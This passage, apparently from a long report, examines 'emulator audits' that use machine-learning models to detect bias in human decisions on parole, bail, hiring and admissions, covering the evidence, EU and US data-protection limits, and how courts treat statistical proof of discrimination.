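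Hong found large differences between commissioners. A commissioner at the 10th percentile had previously granted parole in 4.76% of hearings, and one at the 90th percentile in 34.37%. Some of that difference reflects when they served, since parole became more common over the period. After adjustment for the year and the facts of the case, the odds of parole were about 2.8 times as high with the more lenient commissioner. A candidate with a 10% chance of parole before the stricter commissioner would have about a 24% chance before the more lenient one.

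Part of this gap could still exist because stricter commissioners heard more difficult cases. Hong adjusted for the prison where each hearing took place, and the estimate hardly changed. That makes it less likely that lenient commissioners visited prisons with stronger candidates, but commissioners at the same prison could still have heard different kinds of cases.

The results on race depend heavily on how the analysis treats a psychologist's assessment of each candidate's risk. This assessment was the strongest predictor of the decision among the facts of the case. The table gives each group's odds of parole relative to those of White candidates, so a figure below 1 means worse odds.

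| What the regression adjusts for | Black candidates | Hispanic candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Prison department's data only | 0.95 (not significant) | 1.14 |
| Prison data, facts from transcripts and the full risk score | 0.95 (not significant) | 0.91 |
| The same, with only the part of the risk score that other factors don't predict | 0.84 | 0.89 |

(In one passage, Hong says that Hispanic candidates were 0.55 times as likely to get parole, but none of the results in the main table match that figure.)

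Black candidates tended to get higher risk scores than White candidates with otherwise similar records. Comparing candidates with the same full score leaves out any disadvantage that reaches the commissioner through the score, and the remaining gap is small enough to be due to chance. The last row includes that disadvantage in the effect of race. If a White candidate had a 20% chance of parole, a similar Black candidate would have about a 17% chance.

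The risk score raises the same problem as Harvard's personal rating, because it may reflect the psychologists' bias as well as real differences that the other data omit. An emulator audit that changed a candidate's race but kept the psychologist's report would at best test only the commissioners for bias.

Candidates who hired their own lawyer also had about twice the odds of parole as other candidates with similar records. This could have a disparate impact on groups that are less able to afford a lawyer.

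### Which denials deserve another look?

Reconsideration would apply the analysis to individual cases. Bell and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which the board grants parole to 90% of candidates who have served over 25 years, completed more than 15 programmes and kept a clean disciplinary record for five years. Their software would flag the 10% who were denied for review. The governor's office already reviews every grant of parole but only a small share of denials, and someone denied parole usually waits three to fifteen years for another hearing. A decision doesn't become final for 120 days, which would leave time to review it.

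A tool that looks only for unusual decisions could make racial bias worse. If the board often denied parole to Black candidates it would have released if they had been White, those denials would look normal and the tool would be less likely to flag them. Bell and colleagues suggest that, if the reconnaissance finds such a pattern, a tool could examine every Black candidate's case and flag those where the expected decision would have been different for a non-Black candidate. This is very close to an emulator audit, but it is meant to choose cases for people to review.

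That purpose requires less certainty than an accusation of discrimination, because a false alarm only takes up some of a reviewer's time, while a correct flag could spare someone years in prison. The list would still need careful design. Suppose being Black multiplies a candidate's odds of parole by 0.84, as in the last row of the table. If a tool flagged a case only when changing the candidate's race changed the more likely decision, it would flag Black candidates with a predicted chance between about 46% and 50%. It would miss someone whose chance had fallen from 34% to 30%, a drop of about the same size. Ranking the denied candidates by what their predicted chance of parole would be if they were White would avoid this cut-off.

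Bell and colleagues had not finished building a reconsideration tool when they published their plan. Hong's findings come from the reconnaissance. A trial of such a tool could mix the denials it flags with randomly chosen ones and give them to reviewers who don't know which are which. If the reviewers reversed the flagged decisions more often, the tool would have found cases worth reviewing. Reviewers who shared the board's biases might still leave some unfair denials in place.

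### Testing language models as judges

*LLMs on Trial* (2025) audited 16 language models by asking them to sentence defendants in Chinese case descriptions, varying details such as the defendant's sex and ethnicity. It found widespread inconsistency and bias in the models' decisions. The result matters to any court considering advice from such models, but it isn't evidence about Chinese judges.

### Evidence from randomly assigned judges

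Some courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so over many cases strict and lenient judges get similar defendants, even in ways that nobody recorded. If one judge grants bail in 70% of cases and another in 80%, and there are enough cases to rule out chance, a researcher can attribute the difference to the judges without using a virtual judge.

When cases are not randomly assigned, a judge's identity can reveal a lot about the cases. Zambrano cites research in which a model predicted decisions of the European Court of Human Rights with 65% accuracy from the judges' surnames alone. But the judge elected for the country in the dispute normally sits on the panel, so the surnames also help identify that country. Zambrano also describes a study by Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta that compared three asylum judges who granted many claims with three who granted few or none. Minors and LGBT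 claimants were disproportionately likely to come before the stricter judges. Comparing the judges' grant rates would therefore mix differences in strictness with differences between the claimants.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used the nearly random assignment of judges in New York City to study whether judges released Black and White defendants at different rates when the defendants posed the same risk of misconduct before trial.

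Suppose, for example, that 20% of White defendants and 30% of Black defendants would commit an offence or miss a court date if released. Judges release 84% of the White defendants and 71% of the Black defendants, a gap of 13 percentage points. Among defendants who would do neither, they release 90% of the White defendants and 80% of the Black defendants. Among the rest, they release 60% and 50%. The gap between defendants who pose the same risk is therefore 10 points, and the difference in average risk accounts for only the other 3.

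In practice, nobody knows how the 29 detained Black defendants would have behaved. Random assignment helps because a more lenient judge releases some of the people whom a stricter one would have detained. Researchers can compare the misconduct rates among defendants released by different judges, then extend the trend to an imaginary judge who releases everyone to estimate the risk for the whole group. They can then subtract the misconduct observed among released defendants to estimate how much to expect among the detained ones.

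Arnold, Dobbie and Hull attributed about two thirds of the gap in release rates between White and Black defendants to discrimination in this sense. This is stronger evidence about human decision-makers than any of the virtual judges provide, because it comes from real decisions and does not require the researchers to know everything the judges knew. But the result depends on how the researchers extend the trend. The method also works only where people agree on an outcome, such as misconduct, that should determine the decision, and there is no such outcome for the length of a prison sentence.

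Unlike an emulator audit, the study also captures some disparate impact. If judges detained everyone without a permanent address, and this kept more Black defendants in jail than White defendants who posed the same risk, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull would count the gap as discrimination.

Random assignment could also provide a test of emulators that nobody seems to have tried. Suppose two judges in the same court each release White defendants more often than Black defendants with similar files, one by 12 percentage points and the other by 4. Black and White defendants may differ in ways the files omit, but random assignment gives both judges the same mix of defendants, so the 8-point difference between the gaps must come from how the judges decide. An auditor could train an emulator with each judge's identity as an input, change the race in the files, and check whether the predicted gap is about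 8 points larger for the first judge. With enough judges, this would show whether emulators can identify those with the largest racial gaps. It could not detect a bias that all the judges share, because that bias would cancel out when judges are compared.

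## What data may an auditor obtain and use?

An emulator audit needs the whole file that the decision-maker saw and some indication of the person's sex or race. Privacy law protects some of this information especially strictly. An auditor who wants to know whether a firm discriminates against Muslim applicants must find out which applicants are Muslim, and a list of them could do a lot of harm if misused. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) discusses this problem as a conflict between non-discrimination law and data protection law.

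### Sensitive data in Europe

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from processing data that reveal a person's racial or ethnic origin, religion, health, trade union membership or sexual orientation, among other things, unless an exception applies. The list does not include sex, so if the logistics firm were in Europe, it could in principle test its recruiters for sex bias under the GDPR's ordinary rules, but it would need an exception to test them for racial bias.

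In practice the audit for sex bias might need an exception too, because a cover letter may mention an illness or a year as a union representative. Names can also be sensitive data. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that publishing the name of an official's spouse could indirectly reveal the official's sexual orientation, and that Article 9 applied. By the same logic, an auditor who sorts applicants by the ethnic origin their names suggest is probably processing sensitive data.

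Article 10 covers criminal convictions and offences. Organisations may process such data only under the control of an official authority, or where EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. A university that wanted to train an emulator on criminal judgments would have to find such a law. (Police and criminal courts follow a separate directive when they handle these data for their own work.)

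Article 9 has an exception for scientific research, again with safeguards set by law. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, publishes standard conditions for common kinds of health research, and an organisation that commits to meeting them doesn't need approval for each study. Guerra-Adames and colleagues used the conditions for reusing existing health records, known as MR-004. French privacy rules prevent them from publishing the Bordeaux files, though other researchers may get access through a formal collaboration. Approved users can obtain the Boston data, so the Boston half of the study is easier for outsiders to check, but its results are harder to interpret.

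MR-004 applies only to health research, so it would not help anyone studying the logistics firm. The GDPR treats research as compatible with the purpose for which an organisation first collected the data. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) restates this rule. The rule allows researchers to reuse job applications, but it doesn't lift the prohibition in Article 9. A firm that checks its own recruiters may not be doing scientific research.

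### Does the AI Act permit an emulator audit?

The EU's AI Act separately permits the use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias. This permission originally covered only providers of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes hiring software. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of changes to EU digital law. The part on AI became law in July 2026 as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which extended the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to those that provide or use other AI systems and models.

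The conditions remain strict, as European data protection authorities urged in a joint opinion described by the National Law Review. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, an organisation may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must control access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. The ban on access by other parties could make it hard to hire an outside auditor.

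The permission in Article 4a probably covers only model audits, not emulator audits. The regulation's introduction explains the permission in terms of biases in AI systems or in how organisations use them, and gives the example of a tool that scores applications for permits. An emulator audit looks for the recruiters' bias instead. The article's wording could still cover an emulator, because an emulator is an AI model and the article refers to "possible biases" that could lead to unlawful discrimination, without stating that they must be a model's.

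The AI Act also does not apply to models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, according to the text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026). A university's emulator would therefore fall outside the Act, and presumably could not rely on the Act's permission.

| What the organisation builds | Can it use Article 4a to process data on race? |
|---|---|
| A university's emulator, for research only | Probably not; it would need the GDPR's research exception |
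| A firm's emulator, to check its own recruiters | Probably not, because the suspected bias is the recruiters' |
| A hiring tool trained on the recruiters' decisions | Yes, if the provider meets the conditions |

Oddly, this gives a company that plans to automate hiring a clearer right to look for racial bias in its recruiters' past decisions than a company that only wants to know whether the recruiters are fair. The first company is examining training data, which the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to check for bias. It may also need less sensitive data, since it can test a finished tool on invented applicants. An emulator has to learn from real applications, because invented ones contain no information about how the recruiters decided.

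The part of the Digital Omnibus that would amend the GDPR is not yet law. EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) but still have to negotiate with the European Parliament. The Commission had proposed that data should not count as personal for an organisation with no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. Under that proposal, the GDPR might not have applied at all to an auditor who received coded files without the key. CED (2026), which represents European dentists, objected that companies could train AI on such data without following the rules for sensitive information. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments want to keep the existing definition of personal data.

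Another proposed exception concerns sensitive data that end up in AI training sets incidentally. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* contrasts this exception with Article 4a, which permits deliberate use. The exception for incidental data might cover a stray mention of religion in a cover letter, but it would be a poor fit for an auditor who wants to give the emulator each applicant's race.

### France's ban on profiling judges

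Since March 2019, French law has prohibited anyone from reusing the names of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. According to Zambrano, the maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. The ban applies to any reuse with that purpose or effect, so a researcher could break it without intending to profile anyone.

France's Constitutional Council upheld the ban in 2019, reasoning that profiles could lead to pressure on judges or help litigants pick a favourable court. Profiles can also be unfair to the judges. French appeal courts usually decide in panels and keep their deliberations secret, so a profile may attribute a ruling to a presiding judge whom the other two judges outvoted. Many judges also have too few comparable rulings for a reliable estimate.

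But judges exercise public power, and people whose cases come before them have a strong interest in knowing whether the result depends on which judge hears the case. Experienced lawyers already know a good deal about local judges, so the ban mainly keeps that knowledge from everybody else. Researchers also have no easy substitute for data on judges' real decisions. Zambrano would have preferred to give different judges the same case, but found this impractical, partly because judges tend to take offence when someone suggests they are inconsistent. A law that banned named profiles but allowed research under coded identities would prevent most of the harm with much smaller drawbacks.

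Zambrano tried to work in roughly that way under the existing law. Zambrano first split each ruling, separating the section naming the judge from the section giving the outcome. A language model then extracted the judges' names, and the software replaced each one with a seven-letter word from the French dictionary. Finally, Zambrano extracted the outcomes and matched them to the code words by file name, so the data never linked a real name to an outcome.

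This protects the judges from a casual reader, but probably not from a determined one. The paper lists the city, years of service and number of cases for each of its 13 judges, and a local lawyer could probably recognise some of them. Someone could also use the file names to link the code words back to the original rulings. A French court might not accept the procedure, because the study's purpose was to compare judges and predict their rulings.

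The ban would not prevent an emulator audit of a whole court, such as a test of whether custody rulings favour mothers, if the auditor left out the judges' names. But the auditor could not safely then identify the judges responsible for any bias.

### Job applications in the United States

Federal rules require most private employers in the United States to keep application forms for at least a year, and longer if someone files a discrimination charge. European law, by contrast, requires employers to delete personal data they no longer need. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, advises them to delete rejected applicants' files within two years of the last contact.

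Either period may be too short for an audit. Suppose a firm receives 2,000 applications a year and deletes each one after a year. An auditor needs about 14,300 decisions to detect a two-point gap, and the firm would never hold more than about a seventh of that number. With so few decisions, the auditor could not reliably detect a gap of five points or less.

Many American employers invite applicants to state their race and sex on a voluntary form and keep it separate from the application. Some applicants leave it blank, and those who expect discrimination may be the most likely to do so. If the recruiters never saw the form, the auditor should keep it out of the emulator's training data. Otherwise the emulator could use race as a proxy for information missing from the records, and the audit could report bias where there is none. The auditor can still use the form to group the results by race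 and sex.

### Student, court and parole records

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act limits what American colleges may disclose about current and former students. It covers an applicant's file only if she enrols, so rejected applicants' files are not covered, although state law or the college's own promises may protect them. Colleges may share student records without consent for studies on their behalf, but only to develop or administer predictive tests, run student aid programmes or improve instruction. An audit of admissions officers doesn't clearly fit any of these. A college could more easily have its own staff run the audit, or release files after removing everything that identifies a student.

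Many American court records are public, but important parts of the file often aren't. For example, before a federal judge sentences a defendant, a probation officer usually writes a report on the defendant's life and criminal record, and this report is normally confidential. An emulator trained on the public documents would lack much of the information the judge relied on.

The United States Sentencing Commission publishes data on individual federal sentences without the judges' names. In 2020, researchers matched these data with other public records to identify the judge who passed each sentence. They released the results as a database called JUSTFAIR, but the same project could have been a crime in France.

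Parole records can be hard to get even where the law appears to make them public. Hong's team had to sue for some of California's. Stanford HAI recommends stronger and clearer public records laws so that researchers can get the records they need for such reviews. Those laws would also have to protect the people in the files, because a parole hearing may cover the candidate's medical history and childhood and include statements from the victim's family.

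### The federal demand for admissions data

The federal government made the largest recent attempt to collect American admissions data by race. In August 2025 President Trump gave the Education Department 120 days to gather data on how colleges consider race. The resulting survey, the Admissions and Consumer Transparency Supplement (ACTS), required selective four-year colleges to report on applicants, admitted students and enrolled students by race and sex. They also had to break the figures down by test scores, grades, family income and parents' education, for the current year and the six before it. A college that fails to comply risks fines of up to $71,545 per violation and the loss of federal student aid.

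Seventeen states sued. Judge Saylor (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, found that the department could probably collect such data lawfully, and saw no obvious reason why it could not refer suspicious patterns for enforcement. He objected to the rushed process. The department had opened the survey in December 2025 with a March deadline for most colleges, then changed the forms in January and February. It was also closing itself down. Its statistics centre had shrunk from about 100 employees to 3 by the states' count, or 13 by the government's. The judge wrote that it was unclear who would have access to the data once the centre was gone.

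The April 2026 order paused ACTS reporting for public institutions in the 17 states but kept the deadlines for others (AIR, *Federal Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Affecting ACTS Reporting Deadlines*, 2026). The judge then temporarily halted the survey for more colleges that had joined the case (National Law Review, *Massachusetts Federal Court Tees Up Broader Preliminary Injunction of ACTS Survey*, 2026). AcademicJobs' *The Federal Court Ruling* reports that more than 170 colleges, including private ones, were later protected. Other colleges went through a first round of reporting. Keller's *Learning from the Initial ACTS Reporting* (2026) draws on a survey of nearly 600 college research staff about that round.

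Even a complete ACTS survey could not be used to train an emulator, because it contains totals for groups and no individual applications. It could show that a college admitted fewer Asian Americans than White applicants in the top band of test scores, but not whether their essays or recommendations differed. The totals could also compromise privacy. Eight racial categories, two sexes and five score bands make 80 groups, so a college with 400 applicants would have an average of five people in each. If a group had only one member, its total would reveal whether the college had admitted that person.

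The Justice Department separately sued Harvard for admissions records to check whether the university had stopped using affirmative action. A federal judge dismissed the suit on 2 November 2026, according to ABC News' *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Harvard over federal demand for admissions data* (2026). *DOJ, ED Demand for Harvard Admissions Info Dismissed* (Quinn, 2026) reports that the government may file it again. If the records included individual applications, they could be much more useful for an emulator audit than the survey.

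### Guessing race from names

Often nobody has recorded the protected attribute. French employers generally hold no data on race, partly because in 2007 the Constitutional Council ruled out studies of diversity based on ethnic origin or race. An auditor may then try to infer it. A common American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines a person's surname with their neighbourhood:

P(Black | surname, place) = P(Black | surname) · P(place | Black) / Σᵣ P(*r* | surname) · P(place | *r*)

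The sum covers every racial group *r*. Suppose half the people with the applicant's surname are Black and half are White, and a Black American is five times as likely as a White American to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The estimated chance that the applicant is Black then rises from 50% to about 83% (5/6). The formula assumes that, within each racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live.

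Mistakes in guessing applicants' race can make a gap between groups look smaller. Suppose 80% of the applicants whom the auditor labels Black are Black, and so are 5% of those labelled White. If the mistakes are unrelated to how recruiters treat people, a true gap of four points will appear as (0.80 − 0.05) × 4 = 3 points.

Recruiters may also be guessing race from the names an auditor uses. Suppose they recognise 60% of Black applicants by name, call those applicants back at a rate five percentage points lower than White applicants, and treat the other 40% as they treat White applicants. The callback rate for all Black applicants is then three points lower. An auditor who identifies Black applicants by the same names will measure a gap of five points, which is right for people with those names but too high for Black applicants as a whole.

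An emulator audit depends less on race labels than a regression does, because the auditor can test every file under names that suggest different races. But without knowing the applicant's real race, the auditor can't tell which name fits the rest of the file.

Missing reasons for an outcome can be as serious a problem as missing attributes. A bail record may show that a defendant stayed in jail, but not whether the judge refused to release him or set bail he couldn't afford. An emulator trained on such records could learn a racial gap that comes from differences in wealth, and the auditor would wrongly attribute that gap to how judges treat race.

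### Protecting the files without ruining the test

A language model can memorise parts of its training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2, some containing people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. An emulator trained on job applications could leak the same kind of information, so an organisation may have to guard the model as carefully as the applications.

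The risk of sharing a model depends on how the auditor trained it. According to the formula that Guerra-Adames and colleagues give, training rewarded their main emulator only for predicting the triage score, which did little to encourage memorisation of the notes. They trained a smaller model from scratch, first to fill in missing words in the notes themselves. This encouraged memorisation more, so the smaller model is riskier to share.

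Even if a model never repeats any text, an outsider may be able to infer that an applicant's file was in the training data because the model assigns an unusually high probability to her rejection. Differential privacy reduces this risk by adding random noise during training, which limits how much any one file can change the model. But adding a lot of noise may prevent an audit from detecting a one-point gap.

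An audit could clear biased recruiters if the employer removes identifying details from the files first. If every name is deleted from the applications, the emulator can't learn how recruiters reacted to names, and a test that swaps names will measure only associations left over from the model's general training. Deleting addresses and schools removes other cues to race. Deleting names affects a sex audit less, since pronouns usually remain.

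The employer could instead replace each name with another that suggests the same sex, ethnic background and social class, and each address with one in a similar neighbourhood. The emulator could still learn how the recruiters react. However, someone would have to classify every name first, and an unusual career can identify a person even under a false name.

It may be safer for the files to stay with the employer. The auditor would write the software, and the employer would run it on its own computers and share only the totals. But the employer would then choose which files went into the audit, so the auditor would need to confirm that none were missing, for example by comparing the number of files with the recruitment system's log of applications.

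## Would such an audit count as proof of discrimination?

Suppose the logistics firm hands over its files and an audit finds a clear gap: the emulator puts forward 25% of the women as they are, and 30% when the same files are changed to describe men. The woman who applied to be a shift supervisor wants to use this in court. No court appears to have ruled on an emulator audit, so the best guide is how courts have treated older kinds of statistics. They have often accepted them as evidence of an employer's general practice, but rarely as proof of why one person was turned down.

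### One applicant's claim

In an American civil case, the applicant has to show that her account is more likely true than not. Suppose the emulator is exactly right about the recruiters, and that they put forward 25 of every 100 women but would have put forward 30 had those women been men. Then at least 5 of the 75 rejected women lost their chance because of their sex, and at most 30 did. (It would be 30 only if the recruiters would have rejected all 25 of the women they put forward had those women been men.) The chance that sex decided any one rejection is therefore between 7% and 40%, and even 40% is below the more than 50% she needs.

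She might have a stronger case using the predictions for her own file. If the emulator predicts a 20% chance of success for her as a woman and 70% as a man, at least 50 of every 80 rejected women with her file (63%) would have succeeded as men. But an emulator's predictions for individuals are its least reliable output, as Lee and colleagues found when they retrained their admissions model.

Under American employment law, a rejected woman need only show that sex was a motivating factor, not that it changed the outcome. If the recruiters took a point off every woman's score, sex played a part in all 75 rejections, although it may have changed only five. She would still need evidence that they took a point off her own score, and the firm could avoid paying damages by proving that it would have rejected her anyway.

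Most claimants build evidence of discrimination in steps. The applicant shows that she was qualified and that the firm rejected her in circumstances that suggest discrimination. The firm then gives a reason, and she tries to show that the reason is a pretext. The Supreme Court set out these steps in *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973) and said that statistics on an employer's general practice may help show pretext. An emulator audit could at most support a claim in the same way.

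### Claims about the whole firm

A pattern-or-practice claim concerns the employer's regular practice, so an average is the right kind of evidence. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court held that once the government proves such a pattern, the employer has to show that it had lawful reasons for rejecting each person affected. A finding about the average can therefore help an individual applicant, but only after the court has found a pattern.

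Courts often treat a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as suspicious. An emulator audit can pass that test when the underlying decisions do not. With 3,000 decisions split evenly between men and women, a two-point gap is about 1.25 standard errors, which could easily be chance. If an emulator learns that gap and the auditor runs it on 3,000 pairs with a flip rate of 8.4%, the standard error is

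√(0.084 / 3000) ≈ 0.0053

or 0.53 points, and the same two-point gap becomes 3.8 standard errors. An expert who gave the court only the second figure would mislead it, since the altered copies add no decisions.

A claimant who alleges disparate impact has to identify the practice responsible. The employer can defend the practice as job-related and necessary, and the claimant can respond that a less harmful alternative would have worked as well. Changing the sex listed in a file does not help establish any of these points, but a different edit might.

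Suppose 20% of the women and 5% of the men have a two-year gap in employment, and removing the gap raises the predicted chance of an interview by ten percentage points. The recruiters' dislike of gaps then lowers the predicted chance by an average of two points for women and half a point for men. The claimant would still need the real interview rates to show that women were interviewed less often than men.

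### When the employer has to answer

European law is more promising for the applicant. Under the EU's equality directives, she has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The employer must then prove that there was none. In an ordinary American case, by contrast, the employer only has to offer a reason, and the applicant must still persuade the court that it is false. (The European rule does not extend to criminal cases.)

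The 2006 directive on sex discrimination also defines direct discrimination by comparison with how another person "is, has been or would be treated". The words "would be" allow a comparison with a man who never applied, and an emulator is meant to supply that comparison.

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice show that little evidence may be enough to support a claim of discrimination. In *Danfoss* (1989), women in a large group of employees earned less than men on average, and nobody could tell how the employer set pay. The court held that the employer had to prove its system was fair. In *Meister* (2012), a rejected applicant wanted to know whom the company had hired. She had no right to that information, but the court said that the company's refusal to disclose any information could count among the facts that suggest discrimination. A firm that refuses to give an auditor its files may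 face a similar argument.

Shifting the burden also partly addresses the audit's worst weakness. The effect of an unrecorded test can look like bias in an emulator, but the employer knows about the test and can tell the court. An employer that kept no results might still lose, even if its recruiters were fair. Before shifting the burden, a court should therefore want more than an emulator's skew, which is only a fact about a model. It should also want evidence about the firm itself, such as a gap in its real interview rates between similarly qualified men and women.

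### McCleskey v. Kemp

In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the best-known American ruling of its kind, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to infer bias in a single case from statistics. A Georgia court had sentenced Warren McCleskey, a Black man, to death for killing a White police officer during a robbery. His lawyers relied on a study in which David Baldus and two colleagues examined more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases.

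| | White victim | Black victim |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendant | 22% sentenced to death | 1% |
| White defendant | 8% | 3% |

In a model that adjusted for 39 nonracial factors, defendants charged with killing White people were 4.3 times as likely to get a death sentence as those charged with killing Black people. The defendant's own race made much less difference. Black defendants were 1.1 times as likely as others to get a death sentence.

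The Court assumed that the study was statistically valid and still ruled against McCleskey, by five votes to four. It held that he had to prove that the people who decided his own case acted with discriminatory purpose. In the majority's view, even a sophisticated regression shows only a risk that race affected some sentences, and a smaller risk that it affected any particular one. McCleskey's own expert had testified that such models describe "the effect on the average".

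The numbers in this case were much stronger than in the hiring example. Baldus found that race mattered most in cases of middling seriousness, where juries had a real choice, and he placed McCleskey's case among them. In that group, 34.4% of the cases with White victims ended in a death sentence, compared with 14.4% of those with Black victims. If the cases were otherwise alike, that 20-point difference means at least 58% of the people sentenced to death for killing a White victim would have been spared had the victim been Black. Justice Brennan made essentially this calculation in dissent. But the majority wanted "exceptionally clear proof" before it would infer that anyone had abused the discretion that criminal justice depends on.

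An emulator of one firm's recruiters would be easier to use as proof of discrimination. The Court explained that hundreds of different juries had produced Georgia's sentences, while an employer's decisions over time can fairly count as its own. Applicants for one job are also judged on much the same qualifications, and an employer can explain a disparity in court, which jurors can't. All three reasons count against an emulator trained on a whole state's judges or juries.

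The case also shows that courts can misread accuracy figures. Baldus's largest model had an *r*² between 0.46 and 0.48, meaning that it accounted for nearly half the variation in sentences. The trial judge wrongly took this to mean that the model failed to predict the outcome in half the cases. Only 4% of Black defendants and 7% of White defendants received a death sentence, so a model that predicted "no death sentence" every time would have been right in at least 93% of cases while explaining none of the variation. A judge could easily misread an emulator's kappa in the same way.

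### A law written to allow statistics

California passed its Racial Justice Act in 2020 largely in response to McCleskey. The state's Office of the State Public Defender (2024) describes four ways to show a violation. Two concern biased words or conduct by people such as judges, lawyers and jurors. The other two concern disparities, where prosecutors charge or courts sentence one racial group more harshly than another for similar conduct. Defendants do not have to prove that a particular prosecutor or judge meant to discriminate.

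A defendant has to meet a higher standard at each stage. A "plausible factual foundation" is enough to obtain the prosecution's records. In The Gault Center's *Castro v. Superior Court of Kern* (2026), an appeal court found that county statistics on murder charges and sentences met that standard. To get a hearing, the defendant has to show a "substantial likelihood" of a violation. To win, the defendant has to show that a violation is more likely than not.

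The people being compared must be similar in the ways that matter for charging and sentencing, but they don't have to be identical. According to the First District Appellate Project's *Impact of AB 256 Racial Justice Act for All on the RJA* (2022), a defendant may also argue that a criminal record partly reflects racially biased policing, which would make it a biased control.

Statistical claims have still been slow to succeed. The state's Committee on Revision of the Penal Code found only three that a trial court had decided on the merits after a hearing. Komarla's *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (2026) reports that two of the three failed. The courts rejected the experts' methods and faulted the defence for not giving examples of people whom prosecutors had charged differently for similar conduct. A hypothetical defendant, created by altering a real defendant's details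 for an emulator, would not be such an example, because no prosecutor ever charged him.

The law is also still changing. Legislators strengthened California's Racial Justice Act in 2025, and the California Supreme Court issued its first rulings on it in June 2026. Two justices argued that the court had narrowed the Act's protections, according to *California's Racial Justice Act Goes to Court* (California Courts Newsroom, 2026). The law firm Horvitz & Levy thinks the justices agree that statewide disparities are not enough for relief. If so, an emulator would have to learn from one county's cases, and many counties have too few.

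A separate petition uses 15 studies to challenge the state's whole death penalty system under the California constitution. The Death Penalty Information Center's *California’s Landmark Racial Bias Challenge to the Death Penalty Moves Forward* reports that the petition is going to an evidentiary hearing. That hearing should show how a court treats the kind of evidence that failed in McCleskey.

### The 2026 study of AI-written evidence

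Komarla's study uses AI to write up results, not to predict or imitate anyone's decisions as an emulator audit would. Komarla founded Redo.io, a non-profit whose software uses 95,000 California prison records to prepare evidence for Racial Justice Act claims. A lawyer chooses a group of comparable cases, such as robberies in Contra Costa County with a firearm enhancement, and a sentencing outcome to compare. Ordinary code compares the real outcomes for White prisoners and another ethnic group, and a language model, GPT-5-mini, then turns the results into a written report.

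The code measures the disparity as a relative risk and as an odds ratio, and tests whether it could be due to chance. If 40% of one group and 20% of another got a longer sentence, the relative risk is 0.40/0.20 = 2, while the odds ratio is (0.40/0.60)/(0.20/0.80) ≈ 2.7. Both are correct, but a reader who mistakes the odds ratio for the relative risk will overestimate the disparity, so the report has to explain the difference.

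To evaluate the reports, Komarla generated 30 of them. People with some university training in statistics scored each one from 0 to 1 on several criteria, and so did GPT-5-mini itself.

| What the report should do | Human score | GPT-5-mini's score |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute disparities to systemic factors | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Explain the limits of the data | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Interpret the significance test | 0.84 | 0.89 |
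| Reconcile the different measures | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Explain what the sample size means for the odds ratio | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Overall | 0.76 | 0.71 |

These scores rate the quality of the writing, so a score of 0.76 does not mean that 24% of the statements were false. The study doesn't include an error rate, and nobody measured how often a report would have led a court to the wrong conclusion.

The perfect score is the most worrying result in the table. Komarla instructed the model to attribute disparities to systemic factors and not to any group's tendency to commit crime. There are good reasons to forbid the second explanation, but the figures can't establish the first either. A report could therefore earn full marks for a causal claim that an opposing expert would quickly attack. Without the criterion that received the perfect score, GPT-5-mini's average falls from 0.71 to 0.67.

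The weak scores on sample size matter because some of the samples are small. In one published example, the odds ratio for Mexican prisoners compared with White ones was 1.89, with an interval from 0.78 to 4.55, which is consistent with both no disparity and a very large one. The records also omit anyone who avoided prison, so if White defendants got probation more often, the comparison would miss it.

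The software also makes it easy to try many definitions of a comparable case. That helps a lawyer respond to a judge's objections, but 20 independent comparisons with no real disparity have a 64% chance of producing at least one "significant" result. A court should ask how many comparisons the lawyer ran. Komarla says that lawyers should review every report before using it, which seems right.

### Why testers have a stronger position

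In paired testing, investigators send two people who differ in race or sex to apply for the same job or flat, then compare how they are treated. American courts have long accepted paired testing in housing cases. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed a Black tester to sue over a false statement that no flats were available, although she had never meant to rent one. The law is less settled for employment testers, but a federal appeals court allowed two of them to sue in 2000.

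French law goes further. In 2002 France's highest criminal court accepted evidence from tests that an anti-racism group had run at nightclubs. Since 2006 the penal code has provided that discrimination is still an offence when the victim asked for a job or service in order to expose it. This wording covers people who asked for something, so it fits a real applicant better than an invented CV.

A tester can tell the court that on a certain day the firm turned her away and invited a similar man to an interview. The firm's lawyers can question her, and hers can ask the recruiter why. In an emulator audit, the firm never made a decision about the woman's male double, so the recruiter has no second decision to explain and there is no man to testify alongside her. One pair of testers can still mislead, since a recruiter may choose between two good applicants more or less at random, but the court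 at least knows that both decisions happened.

### The rules on expert evidence

In an American federal court, an expert would have to present the audit under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Since December 2023, the rule has expressly required the side offering the expert to show that the evidence is more likely than not reliable. The expert's opinion must also reflect a reliable application of the method to the case. Capra (2024), reporter for the committee behind the amendment, explains in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* that the committee wanted judges to exclude opinions that go further than the method allows.

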